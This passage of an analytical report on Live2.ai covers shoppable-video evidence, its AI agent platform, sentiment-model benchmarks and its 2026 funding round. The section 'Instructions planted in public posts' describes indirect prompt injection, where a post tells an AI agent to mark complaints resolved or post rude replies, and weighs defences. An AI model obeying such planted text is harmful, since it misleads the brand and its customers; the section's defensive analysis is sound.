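| Casual, watched | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| **All who watched** | **1,700** | **338** | **19.9%** |
| Keen, did not watch | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Casual, did not watch | 8,100 | 162 | 2% |
| **All who did not watch** | **8,300** | **242** | **2.9%** |

Viewers add to their baskets at 6.8 times the rate of non-viewers, almost exactly the figure Live2.ai advertised, but the shop would have had the same 580 baskets without the video.

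A randomised test avoids the problem by showing the video to a random half of the shop's visitors and hiding it from the rest. The shop then compares everyone in each half, including those who were offered the video and didn't watch. Each half has about 500 keen visitors and 4,500 casual ones, so each produces about 290 baskets, and the shop learns that the video doesn't work.

If the video does work and makes each viewer a tenth more likely to add something to their basket, making it available to everyone gives the shop about 34 more baskets, a rise of nearly 6%. Viewers would then be 7.5 times as likely as non-viewers to add something, but that figure would be barely different if the video were useless.

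A 6% rise could still make Live2.ai's product worth its price, even if the advertised figures are greatly exaggerated. The 1,700 views fit easily within the $39 Starter plan. If a third of the extra baskets became orders, the shop would gain 11 orders a month and would need less than $4 of profit on each to cover the fee. Finding and tagging the clips also takes staff time, which may well cost more than the software.

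A small shop can't easily find out, because it would need about 77,000 visitors in each half of the test to detect an effect of this size reliably. At 10,000 visitors a month, that would take 15 months. A large retailer could do it in a week or two, and big brands would do well to ask for such a test before they sign a contract.

### What controlled studies have found

Such comparisons can greatly overstate an effect. Randall Lewis, Justin Rao and David Reiley (2011), in *Here, There, and Everywhere*, studied an advertisement on Yahoo's front page that the site withheld from a random group of users. The ad raised searches for the advertised brand by about 5%. Comparing people who saw the ad with people who didn't, without using the random assignment, gave increases of roughly 870% to 1,200%. People who saw the ad were spending more time online that day, so they did more of everything there,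 including searching.

Better statistics help less than one might hope. In *Close Enough?*, Brett Gordon, Robert Moakler and Florian Zettelmeyer (2023) tried to reproduce the results of 663 randomised advertising experiments at Facebook without using the randomisation. They could adjust for more than 5,000 facts about each user, far more information than a shop's video dashboard has. For outcomes close to a purchase, the median true increase was 5%, but their better method estimated it at 24%.

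These experiments tested adverts, whereas a product video reaches people who are already visiting the shop. It may have a larger effect on them, because it can show something they want to know before buying, such as how a lipstick looks on darker skin. It may also have a smaller effect, since many of them were going to buy anyway. The 5% figure is a reason to be wary of claims of sevenfold increases, but it isn't a forecast for Live2.ai's customers.

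The strongest evidence on content made by customers concerns written reviews and ratings. In *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2016), Michael Luca used the fact that the review site Yelp rounds its ratings to the nearest half star. Two restaurants with nearly identical average scores can therefore display different ratings, which approximates a random experiment. He found that an extra star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%. Only independent restaurants saw this effect, presumably because diners already knew what to expect from chains. If the same holds for cosmetics, customers' posts would help a little-known brand more than L'Oréal or Shiseido, the kind of client Live2.ai most likes to name.

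Judith Chevalier and Dina Mayzlin (2006), in *The Effect of Word of Mouth on Sales*, compared the same books on Amazon and on Barnes & Noble's website, which had different reviews. When a book's reviews improved on one site, its sales there rose relative to its sales on the other. One-star reviews had a larger effect than five-star ones. A brand chooses the posts on its social wall and has an incentive to leave out bad ones, so shoppers may give the wall less weight than open reviews.

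The research on live selling is less useful for this question. In *A New Livestream Retail Analytics Framework*, Neeraj Bharadwaj and colleagues (2022) matched 99,451 live sales pitches with the sales they produced and found that presenters who displayed emotion sold less, even when the emotion was happiness. The study was not randomised. It compares live pitches with each other, so it may help a brand choose a presenter, but it does not estimate what the brand would gain by broadcasting live.

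## The platform of AI agents in 2026

By October 2026, shoppable video was one part of a much larger product. Live2.ai's homepage, *The Operating System for Social Commerce*, describes software that monitors social media on a brand's behalf, identifies what needs attention, and then alerts staff, replies to customers or turns posts into shop content. Sales data from the shop feeds back into the monitoring.

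It is unclear how much of the platform described on the homepage was working, or how much of it customers were using. VCCircle reported that the company works with more than 200 brands, but not how many of them use the agents. Part of the new money is for developing the agents, so some may have been unfinished. Live2.ai's public *Help Center* has dozens of pages on videos, social walls and live streams but none on the agents.

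### Layers, agents and the review loop

The design has four layers. The data layer collects posts and reviews as they appear. The graph layer links each one to the creator, brands, audience and campaign it concerns. An employee could then find, for example, every creator who has praised both a brand's lipstick and a rival's. The intelligence layer contains the language models, the predictive models and the agents. The action layer sends alerts and reports, answers customers and publishes content.

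The eight agents are Social Analyst, Crisis Detection, Brand Reputation, Trend Scout, Campaign Auditor, Influencer Intel, Executive Insights and Autonomous Response. The homepage names them but hardly describes what they do, and some seem to overlap. For example, any of the first three could handle a burst of complaints about broken caps. The agents may be eight separate programs, or one language model with eight sets of instructions. If they share a model, they also share its mistakes, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that either is right.

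Every agent follows the same loop. It takes signals from the graph, plans several steps using models and other tools, and produces a recommendation or a draft action. The software checks the draft against the customer's policies, such as which employees may approve a public reply. An approval threshold determines which drafts go to a person, who can approve them, override them or use them to retrain the agent. Live2.ai also promises a log of what each agent did, a way to replay its steps and a "kill switch" to stop it.

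The homepage's diagram puts "Actions" fourth and "Human Loop" fifth, so it is unclear whether people review an action before or after it happens. Approval makes sense only beforehand, but overriding and retraining can happen afterwards. The order hardly matters for a weekly report, but an angry customer could take a screenshot of a reply before anyone reviews it.

### One trend, from first posts to a shop page

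Suppose people start posting about "teacup lips", a made-up trend for sheer lipstick with blurred edges. Live2.ai's outline for such a case starts with an emerging signal, followed by validation, a written brief, creative approval and publication. The company doesn't specify which agent handles each step, so the table matches them based on the agents' names.

| Day | What happens | Layer | Agent |
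|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The software collects the first 60 posts that use the phrase | Data | None |
| Monday | It links 22 of them to the brand's lipstick and to the people who posted them | Graph | None |
| Tuesday | Mentions rise far above their usual level, and the software reports a trend | Intelligence | Trend Scout |
| Tuesday | A summary explains that people like how the lipstick blurs, though some find it drying | Intelligence | Social Analyst |
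| Wednesday | The software picks out a good clip by a customer and drafts a brief for using it | Intelligence | Influencer Intel |
| Wednesday | The brief passes the policy checks, and a manager approves it | Action | None: human review |
| Wednesday | The brand asks the customer for permission | Action | None |
| Friday | She agrees, an employee tags the right shade, and the clip appears in the brand's shop | Action | None |
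| Next week | Views and sales go back into the graph, and the brand gets a report on the clip | Graph, intelligence | Campaign Auditor |

The agents save the most time at the start, when employees would otherwise have to read thousands of posts. The agents can do little about the wait for a customer's permission. According to *Request Rights*, a page in the help centre, an employee writes a request and the software posts it as a comment under the customer's post. If the customer approves, the post moves from the "Curated Media" tab to the "Approved Media" tab. The customer may not notice the comment for days, or may mistake it for a scam.

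A brand can improve its chances of getting a clip by asking several creators. If each has a 30% chance of agreeing within a day, and their answers are independent, asking ten gives a 97% chance of at least one clip. But the brand would then be sending much the same public comment to ten people, which may seem less charming.

### How monitoring software measures a trend

Social listening relies mainly on three measures. Live2.ai shows the first two on its homepage, along with spike alerts, but doesn't publish its formulas, so these are the standard ones.

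**Share of voice** is the brand's share of all mentions in a chosen group of brands:

*share of voice = brand's mentions ÷ mentions of all brands in the group × 100*

With 1,740 mentions out of 5,000, the brand's share is 34.8%. If an employee removes a rival with 1,000 mentions from the group, the share rises to 43.5% even though nobody has posted anything new. The measure also counts complaints the same as praise, so a scandal can raise it.

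**Net sentiment** subtracts negative posts from positive ones:

*net sentiment = (positive − negative) ÷ total × 100*

Companies differ over whether the total includes neutral posts. A brand with 600 positive, 100 negative and 300 neutral posts scores +50 if neutral posts count and +71 if they don't. Two vendors' scores are comparable only if both use the same rule.

A **spike score** expresses how unusual the current number of mentions is:

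*spike score = (current mentions − recent average) ÷ recent standard deviation*

The standard deviation measures how much the number normally varies. Suppose that over the previous 28 days, the lipstick averaged 40 mentions between 6 and 7 p.m., with a standard deviation of 10. If it gets 90 in that hour today, the score is 5. A common rule is to raise an alarm above 3.

The baseline is "rolling" because the 28 days move forward with the calendar. This lets the software adjust to a growing brand, but each spike also becomes part of the baseline for the following days. If the lipstick gets 90 mentions at the same hour on the second and third days, the score falls to about 3.6 and then 2.9. The alarm stops even though people are posting as much as before. Slow growth may never set it off.

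The rule also produces false alarms. If mentions followed a bell curve, chance alone would push the score above 3 about once in 740 hours, or 12 times a year. A brand that tracks 100 products and phrases would get nearly 1,200 such alarms a year. People copy each other, so real posts come in bursts and the true number would probably be higher.

### Why most flagged posts can be false alarms

A related problem is that when few posts need action, most of the posts that software flags can be false alarms. Suppose a brand gets 10,000 posts, of which 100 need a response, such as reports of an allergic reaction, and a detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the 100 urgent posts, but also 495 (5%) of the other 9,900. Only 95 of the 590 flagged posts, or 16%, need a response.

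This happens because harmless posts outnumber urgent ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on harmless posts produces more flags than a high success rate on urgent ones. Overall accuracy hides the problem, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99% of posts correctly, which beats 95%.

| Detector | Flagged | Real | False | Urgent posts missed | Share of flags that are real |
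|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right on 95% of both kinds | 590 | 95 | 495 | 5 | 16% |
| Right on 95% of urgent posts and 99% of others | 194 | 95 | 99 | 5 | 49% |
| Two independent 95% checks that must agree | 115 | 90 | 25 | 10 | 78% |

The last row holds only if the two agents' errors are unrelated. Two agents that misread sarcasm in the same way would make many of the same errors, so having the second check the first would help less than the row suggests.

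Even the worst detector in the table is useful for sending alerts. An employee who spends a minute on each post needs about 10 hours to read the 590 flagged posts, instead of 167 hours to read all 10,000. If the software replied automatically to every flagged post, however, 495 people would get an answer to a problem they didn't have, which could be embarrassing.

Software can therefore use different thresholds for different actions. For example, according to the documentation for *Livestream Moderation*, a product from another company, social.plus, the software by default flags content when it is more than 40% confident that the content is inappropriate, and terminates it only above 75%. Lowering either threshold catches more bad content but also more innocent content. Live2.ai mentions approval thresholds but gives no default values.

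### Reading sentiment and sarcasm across languages

Recent models classify plain sentiment about as well as people do. In *Cross-Cultural Transfer of Emoji Semantics and Sentiment in Financial Social Media* (2026), three people labelled 2,700 tweets in English, Spanish, Japanese and Turkish as optimistic or pessimistic about prices. GPT-5's labels agreed with the human majority at a rate of 0.80, compared with 0.67 to 0.71 between the humans.

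That comparison slightly overstates the model's advantage, because a majority of three people is more reliable than any one of them. If the figures are simple rates of agreement and the people made independent errors, a fourth person of the same ability would match the majority about 75% of the time, still about five points below GPT-5. The task was also easier than the one a brand faces, because the tweets were half positive and half negative, while most posts that mention a lipstick are probably neither.

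*HUME* (2025) compared people with models on several sets of texts:

| Texts | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic sentiment | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| English sentiment | 77.5 | 100.0 |
| Norwegian sentiment | 85.0 | 92.5 |
| Russian sentiment | 92.5 | 87.5 |
| English tweets | 84.4 | 68.9 |

The tweets are the most relevant to Live2.ai, and GPT-5 did much worse than people on them. But the scores in each row seem to come from only about 40 to 45 texts, so the gap is about seven texts for tweets and one for Arabic. GPT-5's perfect score in English may also mean that those texts were in its training data.

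Sarcasm is harder because a complaint like "Great, a lipstick that lasts a whole ten minutes" contains a positive word and no negative ones. If 50 of the 600 positive posts in the earlier example were sarcastic complaints, net sentiment would be +57 instead of +71.

Telling satire from news is even harder when people mix languages, as many Indians do. *Small Wins Big* (Majumder and Sen, 2026) tested four small open models on 2,344 headlines in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Half came from the satirical site The Onion and half from HuffPost. Given no examples, the best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the best model on the English originals. Guessing would score 50%. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task reached 84%.

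The test has two weaknesses. Another language model translated the headlines, and the researchers judged 15% of a sample of its translations unsatisfactory. The trained model had seen thousands of headlines from the same two publications, so it may have learned The Onion's style instead of sarcasm in general, and it might do worse on other sarcasm, such as a teenager's complaint about lipstick.

The leading models of 2026 could not reliably detect satire in mixed-language sentences. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences* (2026) reported scores without examples of 61.2% for GPT-5, 59.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 60.1% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B scored 62.4%, and 73.9% after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Even the small Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024, reached 67.7% after fine-tuning.

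Fine-tuning in one language doesn't fully carry over to another. *SarcasmReasoner* (2026) trained models to detect sarcasm in English and Chinese from several kinds of input, including text. It measured performance by F1 score, which falls when a model misses sarcasm or raises false alarms. On the English test, the English-trained model scored 69.1% and the Chinese-trained model 63.7%. On the Chinese test, the Chinese-trained model scored 69.8% and the English-trained model 59.7%.

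Similar losses occur within a single language. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark in which models trained on English from countries such as Britain did worse on English from countries such as India, especially with sarcasm. A review in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 classified political tweets more accurately than experts did, but finds that such results often fail to hold for other tasks and languages.

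A brand could reasonably trust a model's reading of straightforward posts in a major language, but has much less reason to trust its reading of jokes in Hinglish. Live2.ai advertises "80+ market language coverage", which might mean 80 languages or 80 countries. It might also mean only that the software can collect the posts, not that it can interpret them. Live2.ai is based in Bengaluru and has Indian customers, so it is well placed to fine-tune a model on mixed-language posts, but it hasn't said whether it has done so.

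### Predicting which posts will spread

A panel on Live2.ai's homepage labels a beauty trend "Predicted breakout in 48h" with 93% confidence. The 93% figure is meaningful only if about 93 of every 100 trends labeled this way do break out. Readers would need a list of past predictions, including the wrong ones, and a definition of "breakout" set in advance to check this, but Live2.ai publishes neither.

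Most research on prediction concerns an easier task. *AutoCas* (2025) gave language models data on the early spread of messages on Twitter and its Chinese counterpart Weibo, then used them to predict how many times people would repost each message. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

Early spread is very informative about later spread. In *Can Cascades Be Predicted?* (2014), Justin Cheng and colleagues predicted whether photos already shared five times on Facebook would double their number of shares. They were right about 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

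It is much harder to predict how far a post will spread before it starts spreading. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin and colleagues had extensive data on Twitter users, the content of their posts and their past success, but their best models explained less than half of the variation in how far posts spread. They argued that some of the rest is inherently unpredictable, because small accidents early on, such as one celebrity seeing a post, have large effects. Better models have appeared since, but they can't remove that uncertainty.

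A trend like "teacup lips" is harder to predict than a single post in that it has no clear beginning or end, and people may use several names for it. It is easier in that it consists of many posts, so chance events affecting any one of them matter less. The studies of single posts therefore don't rule out 93% confidence, but they do give a brand reason to check the figure. It could do that cheaply by recording the predictions for three months before acting on any of them.

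### Agents that answer customers

Live2.ai's *Effortless Social Media Management* page advertises an inbox that ranks messages by tone and urgency, and a cut of more than 80% in the average time to a first response. Automatic replies make fast responses easy, but response time doesn't show whether the replies were correct.

Salesforce researchers tested whether agents could do such work in *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang and colleagues, 2025). They built a simulated company with customer records and gave agents 19 kinds of task in sales, service and pricing. The best agents succeeded in about 58% of cases when the request contained everything they needed, but in about 35% when they had to ask the customer for missing details. The agents also showed almost no awareness that some information was confidential unless the researchers told them so.

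Newer models are much more capable, so those rates are probably out of date. The drop between the two settings is still relevant because people who complain in Instagram comments rarely include their order number.

Customers also need consistent answers, and an average success rate doesn't measure consistency. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024) had agents repeat the same customer-service tasks. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on average, and in the retail setting its chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task was below 25%. If errors were independent, even an agent with a 95% success rate would succeed on all eight attempts only 66% of the time.

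A brand's AI agent that sends 500 replies a day and gets 98% of them right still makes ten public mistakes daily. Most will be harmless, but some may commit the brand to something. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip.

### Instructions planted in public posts

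An agent that reads social media processes text written by strangers, some of whom may write posts aimed at the agent. A language model receives its instructions and the post it is analysing as one stream of text and doesn't reliably distinguish them, so it may follow a sentence in the post that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

A post could include a line telling any AI system to record the complaints beside it as resolved. A human reader would ignore the line, but an agent might obey it, and the complaints would disappear from the brand's reports. A rival could use the same method to inflate a trend, and a prankster could try to get the brand's account to post something rude.

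Approval thresholds help most against the prankster. If a manager must approve every public reply, a rude one probably won't be posted. Thresholds also limit the damage from a single expensive action, such as a large refund.

Approval requirements do much less about the missing complaints, because the agent hasn't proposed an action for anyone to approve. The manager sees a report that shows no problem and has no reason to look further. Thresholds based on the agent's own confidence are weak protection, since a model acting on a false instruction may still report high confidence. Limits on single actions can miss an attack made of many small ones. If an agent may give out Rs 500 vouchers without approval, 1,000 successful fake complaints cost the brand Rs 5 lakh.

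Human review also has limits. A manager who reads only the agent's summary may never see the planted line. If 99 of 100 drafts are fine, she may also stop reading them closely. *Governing AI Agents*, from a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, lists human oversight among five unresolved problems and warns that meaningful intervention becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous.

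A stronger protection is to restrict what the model that reads the posts can do. It might return only fixed labels for things like the product, tone and urgency, while a second model that never sees the posts decides what to do. An instruction planted in a post could then cause a wrong label but couldn't dictate a reply. But the second model can't write a good answer to a complaint it hasn't read, so a person would have to answer the unusual ones.

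Live2.ai's homepage lists security certifications, encryption and controls on who can log in. These protect customers' data and accounts, but they don't stop a model from following instructions in a post.

### What Live2.ai leaves out

Live2.ai doesn't name the models it uses. Its homepage mentions "LLM orchestration", which suggests it uses several language models, perhaps rented from other companies. Customers would want to know which ones, because the choice affects where their data goes and an agent's behaviour can change when a supplier updates a model.

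The company gives no error rates for any agent in any language. It promises "eval suites" (collections of tests), so it may well show results to customers privately. The most useful figure would be the share of flagged posts that were flagged correctly, broken down by language.

Live2.ai also doesn't disclose how much the agents do without approval. One of the eight agents is called Autonomous Response, yet Live2.ai promises human review on the same page. Both can be true if the software answers questions about opening hours by itself and passes complaints to a person. But the description would fit a brand that lets 5% of replies go out unchecked as well as one that allows 95%.

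The homepage advertises capacity for a billion events a day without saying how many the platform handles. An illustration on the same page shows a brand with 18,200 mentions an hour, and it would take about 2,300 brands of that size to produce a billion mentions a day. (The company may also count video views and clicks, which are far more common than mentions.)

The most impressive numbers on the homepage appear in drawings of what a customer's screen might look like and are not reported results. The "+218%" for AI-assisted conversion is in a drawing of a shopping chat that recommends an "Aurora Set" for $42, with no real customer or period identified and no explanation of the baseline. The trend with 93% confidence and the "trust score" of 96 come from similar drawings.

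An older product page, *Build Trust, Increase Engagement & Boost Conversions with Live2.ai Social Wall*, presents its figures as results, including a 274% increase in conversions. But it labels them "Key Industry Performance Results" and gives no source, so they may not describe Live2.ai's customers. The social media management page claims a "10x Monthly Increase in Engagement", which is implausible as a sustained rate because it would multiply engagement by a trillion in a year.

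## The October 2026 round

Live2.ai plans to spend part of its new money on the agents, but the split of the Rs 130 crore between the company and the shareholders who sold is not public. When VCCircle reported the round on October 27, 2026, Live2.ai said only that the sellers were some early-stage investors and angels (individuals who invest their own money).

IvyCap led the round and is the only investor in it that VCCircle names. VCCircle's headline calls Live2.ai "Sony Innovation Fund-backed", but Sony invested earlier, and the article doesn't say whether Sony bought or sold shares in this round. A lead investor usually puts in the most money, so IvyCap may have supplied all of the Rs 130 crore or only the largest part.

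The round was 7.3 times as large as the 2019 round in rupees but only 5.6 times as large in dollars, because the rupee fell from about 71 per dollar to about 93. The dollar figure better indicates what the money can buy, since much of the planned spending is abroad.

### How much the company might receive

The three splits below are illustrations. The last column assumes that Live2.ai spends all its new money on 50 overseas employees who cost $120,000 a year each.

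| Primary share of the round | Live2.ai receives | Sellers receive | The money lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Rs 65 crore ($7.0 million) | Rs 65 crore | 14 months |
| 70% | Rs 91 crore ($9.8 million) | Rs 39 crore | 20 months |
| 90% | Rs 117 crore ($12.6 million) | Rs 13 crore | 25 months |

The company would have almost a year longer in the last case than in the first to earn back the cost of the hires. The last case is probably too optimistic, though, because one likely seller alone would have received more than Rs 13 crore.

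### Did Xelpmoc sell?

That seller is Xelpmoc, whose board approved the sale of its Woovly shares for Rs 14.58 crore. If the Reuters item on the sale dates from September 2026, the approval came about six weeks before Live2.ai announced a round in which early investors sold shares.

Xelpmoc also needed the money. In June 2026 its finance chief, Koora, told investors that it had enough cash for 10 to 12 months, and a buyer who had read the transcript could have bargained hard. Its audited net loss for the year to March was Rs 7.4 crore, so Rs 14.58 crore would cover about two more years of losses at that rate.

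Xelpmoc's balance sheet is loosely consistent with a sale. According to Screener, its reserves, the part of shareholders' funds that absorbs losses and changes in the value of investments, fell by Rs 7.5 crore between March and September 2026. Two quarters of losses at the latest rate would account for about Rs 4.4 crore of that. The remaining Rs 3.1 crore is close to the Rs 3.3 crore gap between the sale price and Xelpmoc's March 2025 valuation of its Woovly stake. This could easily be a coincidence, since Xelpmoc may have marked down other startups, and tax and staff share options also affect reserves.

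If Xelpmoc did sell in the round, its shares made up 11% of the total. The primary part would then be at most Rs 115 crore, or 89%, and the other sellers' shares would reduce it further.

### Estimating the valuation

Dividing the value of Xelpmoc's stake by the percentage of Live2.ai it represents gives one estimate of the company's undisclosed valuation. The stake's value is fairly well established, at Rs 17.9 crore in the March 2025 accounts and, if the sale covered the whole stake, Rs 14.58 crore in the sale.

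Xelpmoc's current stake is unclear because its old figure of 13.74% predates the investment from Sony and others, which should have reduced it. The table shows what several possible stakes would imply for Live2.ai's valuation. The last column treats the sale price as pre-money and assumes that 70% of the round is primary.

| Xelpmoc's stake | Company's value, from March 2025 accounts | Company's value, from the sale | Stake bought in the round |
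|---|---|---|---|
| 13.74% | Rs 130 crore | Rs 106 crore | 66% |
| 10% | Rs 179 crore | Rs 146 crore | 55% |
| 5% | Rs 358 crore | Rs 292 crore | 34% |
| 3% | Rs 597 crore | Rs 486 crore | 23% |

In the first two rows, the buyers would own most of the company. Founders rarely give up control in a round like this one, and VCCircle doesn't suggest that these founders did. So the simple calculation with the old 13.74% figure, which values the whole company at about the size of the round, almost certainly gives too low a value.

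The lower rows have a separate problem, because they require a lot of dilution. Even three rounds that each sold a quarter of the company would have reduced a 13.74% stake only to 5.8%. VCCircle mentions "multiple tranches" of early funding, so that much dilution is possible, but Woovly never seemed to raise much at a time.

A discount on the old shares would help explain the numbers. If Xelpmoc held 8% and accepted a price 40% below that of the new shares, its stake would have been worth Rs 24.3 crore at the full price. The whole company would then have been worth about Rs 304 crore (some $33 million), or eight times the ARR reported in June 2026. That seems a reasonable guess for its value before the new investment, though Rs 200 crore or Rs 500 crore wouldn't be surprising either.

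### Why the accounting value is rough

Xelpmoc carries its startup shares at "fair value", an estimate of what they would fetch in an orderly sale. Startup shares are harder to value than listed ones because they may not change hands for years. Xelpmoc's chief executive, Chattopadhyay, said on the June call that its valuations are conservative because they are based on "a particular transaction" rather than optimism.

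The values therefore move in jumps. In the year to March 2026, Xelpmoc recorded gains of Rs 19.5 crore on its startup shares. About Rs 17.2 crore came in the first half, when it appears to have sold its Mihup shares. It recorded no change from October to December, then another Rs 2.3 crore from January to March. The startups presumably gained or lost customers in the autumn too, but without a new deal, this did not change the recorded value of the shares.

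The price paid in a deal can also be a poor guide to the value of other shares in the same company. If an investor such as Sony pays Rs 1,000 for a preference share, an ordinary share with weaker rights might be worth only Rs 800, so valuing both at Rs 1,000 would overstate the ordinary share's value by a quarter. Xelpmoc might discover this only when it tried to sell, which is one possible reason it accepted less for Woovly than the value in its own accounts.

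These estimates strongly affect Xelpmoc's results because gains on startup shares count toward its "total comprehensive income", though not its profit. In the year to March 2026, those gains turned a net loss of Rs 7.4 crore into a total gain of Rs 10.1 crore. The auditor's clean opinion on the accounts supports the way Xelpmoc made the estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone would pay those prices.

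### What the money is for

Live2.ai has listed four uses for the primary money, without putting an amount on any of them.

Live2.ai will develop its "agentic intelligence layer", and agents are expensive to run as well as to build. A shoppable video costs little to show again, but an agent has to process every new post. A brand with 18,200 mentions an hour, the number in Live2.ai's own illustration, gets about 13 million posts a month. If each post takes 200 tokens (pieces of words) and a model costs $1 per million tokens, reading them costs about $2,600 a month. The average brand was paying Live2.ai about $1,400. A model at a tenth of the price would solve the problem, and such a busy brand would presumably pay more than average, but Live2.ai will have to watch this cost more closely than it did with videos.

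Live2.ai will spend some of the money on selling to large companies and global consumer brands, which tends to be slow. Chattopadhyay told investors that customers try Xelpmoc's AI software for three to four months, then need more time to approve a purchase, and that the largest organisations take even longer. Xelpmoc's software analyses documents and isn't much like Live2.ai's, but big buyers are likely to be just as careful with software that can reply to the public in their name. Salespeople hired at the start of 2027 might not bring in much revenue until the end of the year.

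Live2.ai also plans to strengthen its cloud infrastructure in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. A European brand may insist that its customers' data stay in Europe, and Live2.ai can't win that contract without servers there. It already advertises regional clouds in all three places, so the money should expand them. Running three regions costs more than running one, even before they have many customers.

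The last use of the money is hiring in engineering, data science and customer success (helping customers use the product so that they renew). VCCircle lists North America, Europe, Singapore and India as the locations. The mix of locations will affect the cost more than the number of people hired. The 50 overseas employees in the earlier illustration would cost $6 million a year, which is more than Live2.ai's ARR in June 2026 and would pay for more than 600 people in India at the Rs 8 lakh a year assumed for each of Woovly's staff. Spending close to that much would end the company's run of positive EBITDA, which would be expected after a round raised for expansion.

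### The chief executive's case

Venkat told VCCircle that brands are "drowning in signals and starved of action". In his view, conversations, creators' posts and trend spikes all require decisions that affect revenue, and brands make most of those decisions too late or never. The funding would let Live2.ai run detection, decision and action in a single governed loop.

In a large company, one team may watch social media, another run the online shop and a third clear legal rights, each with its own software. A trend could be over before all three agree on what to do, and a shared system might well save days.

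Venkat exaggerates when he says that every conversation is a revenue decision, since most posts about a lipstick require nothing from the company that makes it. He also gave no evidence that Live2.ai's customers act faster than others, or that acting faster earns them more. A good first piece of evidence would be the median number of days from first alert to published content, before and after a brand adopted the software.

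### IvyCap and its reasons

IvyCap, a Mumbai-based venture capital firm founded in 2011, reportedly closed its third fund in early 2024 at about Rs 2,100 crore. If it invested from that fund, the whole Rs 130 crore would be about 6% of the fund. That is large for one holding but not extraordinary, so IvyCap could have supplied the round alone.

VCCircle quotes nobody from IvyCap, so the firm's reasons for investing can only be inferred from its other investments. The most similar is Spector.ai, a Bengaluru startup that makes AI agents to monitor industrial equipment. IvyCap led its Rs 58 crore round in January 2026, according to Entrepreneur India's *Spector.ai Raises INR 58 Cr Funding Led by IvyCap Ventures* (2026). Like Live2.ai, Spector.ai combines agents with a graph that links pieces of information, and it planned to spend the money on product development and on large customers around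 the world. With Live2.ai, IvyCap backed much the same plan in marketing, in a round more than twice as large.

IvyCap has also made smaller investments in AI. Outlook Business' *AI Start-Up Beatoven.ai Raises Rs 11 Crore In Pre-Series A Round* lists IvyCap among the new investors in the music-generation startup. Capital 2B led that round.

IvyCap's best-known success is Purplle, an Indian online beauty retailer, so it may know more than most investors about how cosmetics brands sell online. That would help it judge Live2.ai, whose named customers include Schwarzkopf and Shiseido. Venkat praised IvyCap's record of "building category leaders out of India". Purplle partly supports that claim, but selling cosmetics to Indian consumers is a different business from selling software to companies in Europe and America, and Spector.ai and Beatoven.ai are too young to confirm or refute it.

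### More than 200 brands

VCCircle reports that Live2.ai works with more than 200 brands. Koora gave figures of 280 in June 2025 and 245 in June 2026. Both are consistent with "more than 200", so the new figure isn't evidence that the number has fallen or grown since June 2026. The company would probably have said so if it had passed 300.

The count may also cover fewer places. VCCircle describes the brands as being "across the US, Europe and Southeast Asia", with no mention of India, yet Live2.ai displays the logos of Indian brands such as the pet food maker Drools. If the company left its Indian customers out of the count, 200 elsewhere and 45 in India would give exactly the 245 from June. (Or the reporter may simply have left India out of the list.)

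Small shops may also have left, or Live2.ai may have stopped counting those on its free plan. Losing paying shops would reduce its revenue, but excluding free users from the count would not.

Henkel appears in all four customer lists from June 2025 to October 2026. Shiseido was in the first list, but not in Xelpmoc's in November 2025 or the one in June 2026. It was back in October, so a missing name doesn't show that a customer left. Unilever appeared in June 2026 but not in VCCircle's shorter list.

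Some of the names are imprecise. VCCircle specifies "Henkel's Schwarzkopf", but the contract might cover one country or many. It also lists "Titan Brands", which could be the Indian watch and jewellery maker that Xelpmoc calls Titan Group, or an American fitness equipment seller with that exact name.

### Revenue from outside India

TrustList reported that about 90% of Live2.ai's revenue comes from outside India. VCCircle's account, which draws on the company's statement, doesn't include this figure. It is plausible because Live2.ai has European and American customers, but it is tentative until confirmed by the company or in its accounts.

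If it is true of ARR, about $3.7 million of the $4.1 million came from abroad. The 200 brands abroad would then pay an average of $18,450 a year, and the 45 in India $9,100. That would be a good reason to hire salespeople overseas. Live2.ai would also gain from a weak rupee, because it would earn in dollars and euros and pay many of its staff in rupees.

If the 90% figure covers the whole company, it also limits how large the old shopping marketplace can be. Even if all $4.1 million of software revenue came from abroad, Indian revenue, including the marketplace's, could be no more than about $460,000 a year. The shopping app once claimed $1.4 million in net revenue, so either the marketplace had shrunk to a fraction of its former size or the 90% figure excludes it.

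"Outside India" may also refer to where the customer pays from rather than where it uses the software. If Henkel's head office in Germany paid for a campaign aimed at Indian shoppers, the revenue would count as foreign. Live2.ai could therefore have a high share of foreign revenue even if much of its work concerned India.

### Two similar rounds

Kapture CX, an Indian company that sells customer-service software, raised $10 million in June 2026 and, like Live2.ai, called its round a pre-Series B. Ripik.ai, which makes AI for factories, raised $14 million in November and called it a Series B. Live2.ai's round was 40% larger than Kapture CX's and the same size as Ripik.ai's.

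The secondary sales could change the ranking. If 70% of Live2.ai's round was primary, the company received about $9.8 million. If Kapture CX and Ripik.ai sold only new shares, that is slightly less than Kapture CX received and well below Ripik.ai's $14 million.

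## Competitors, access to social data and legal limits in late 2026

Live2.ai's largest rivals have more than 100 times its revenue, and a newer company with a very similar product raised twice as much in a single round. Nearly all of these companies depend on posts from social networks they don't control.

### The established listening firms

Sprinklr, a New York company, sells software to very large businesses for social listening, advertising, publishing and running contact centres. Sprout Social, in Chicago, sells a smaller range of tools to marketing teams, who use them to schedule posts, answer customers and work with influencers. It also has an AI agent called Trellis. The table compares figures from Sprinklr (2026) and Sprout Social (2026), the companies' summer results, with Xelpmoc's figures for Live2.ai.

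| | Sprinklr | Sprout Social | Live2.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $867 million (forecast) | $494 million (forecast) | $4.1 million (ARR in June) |
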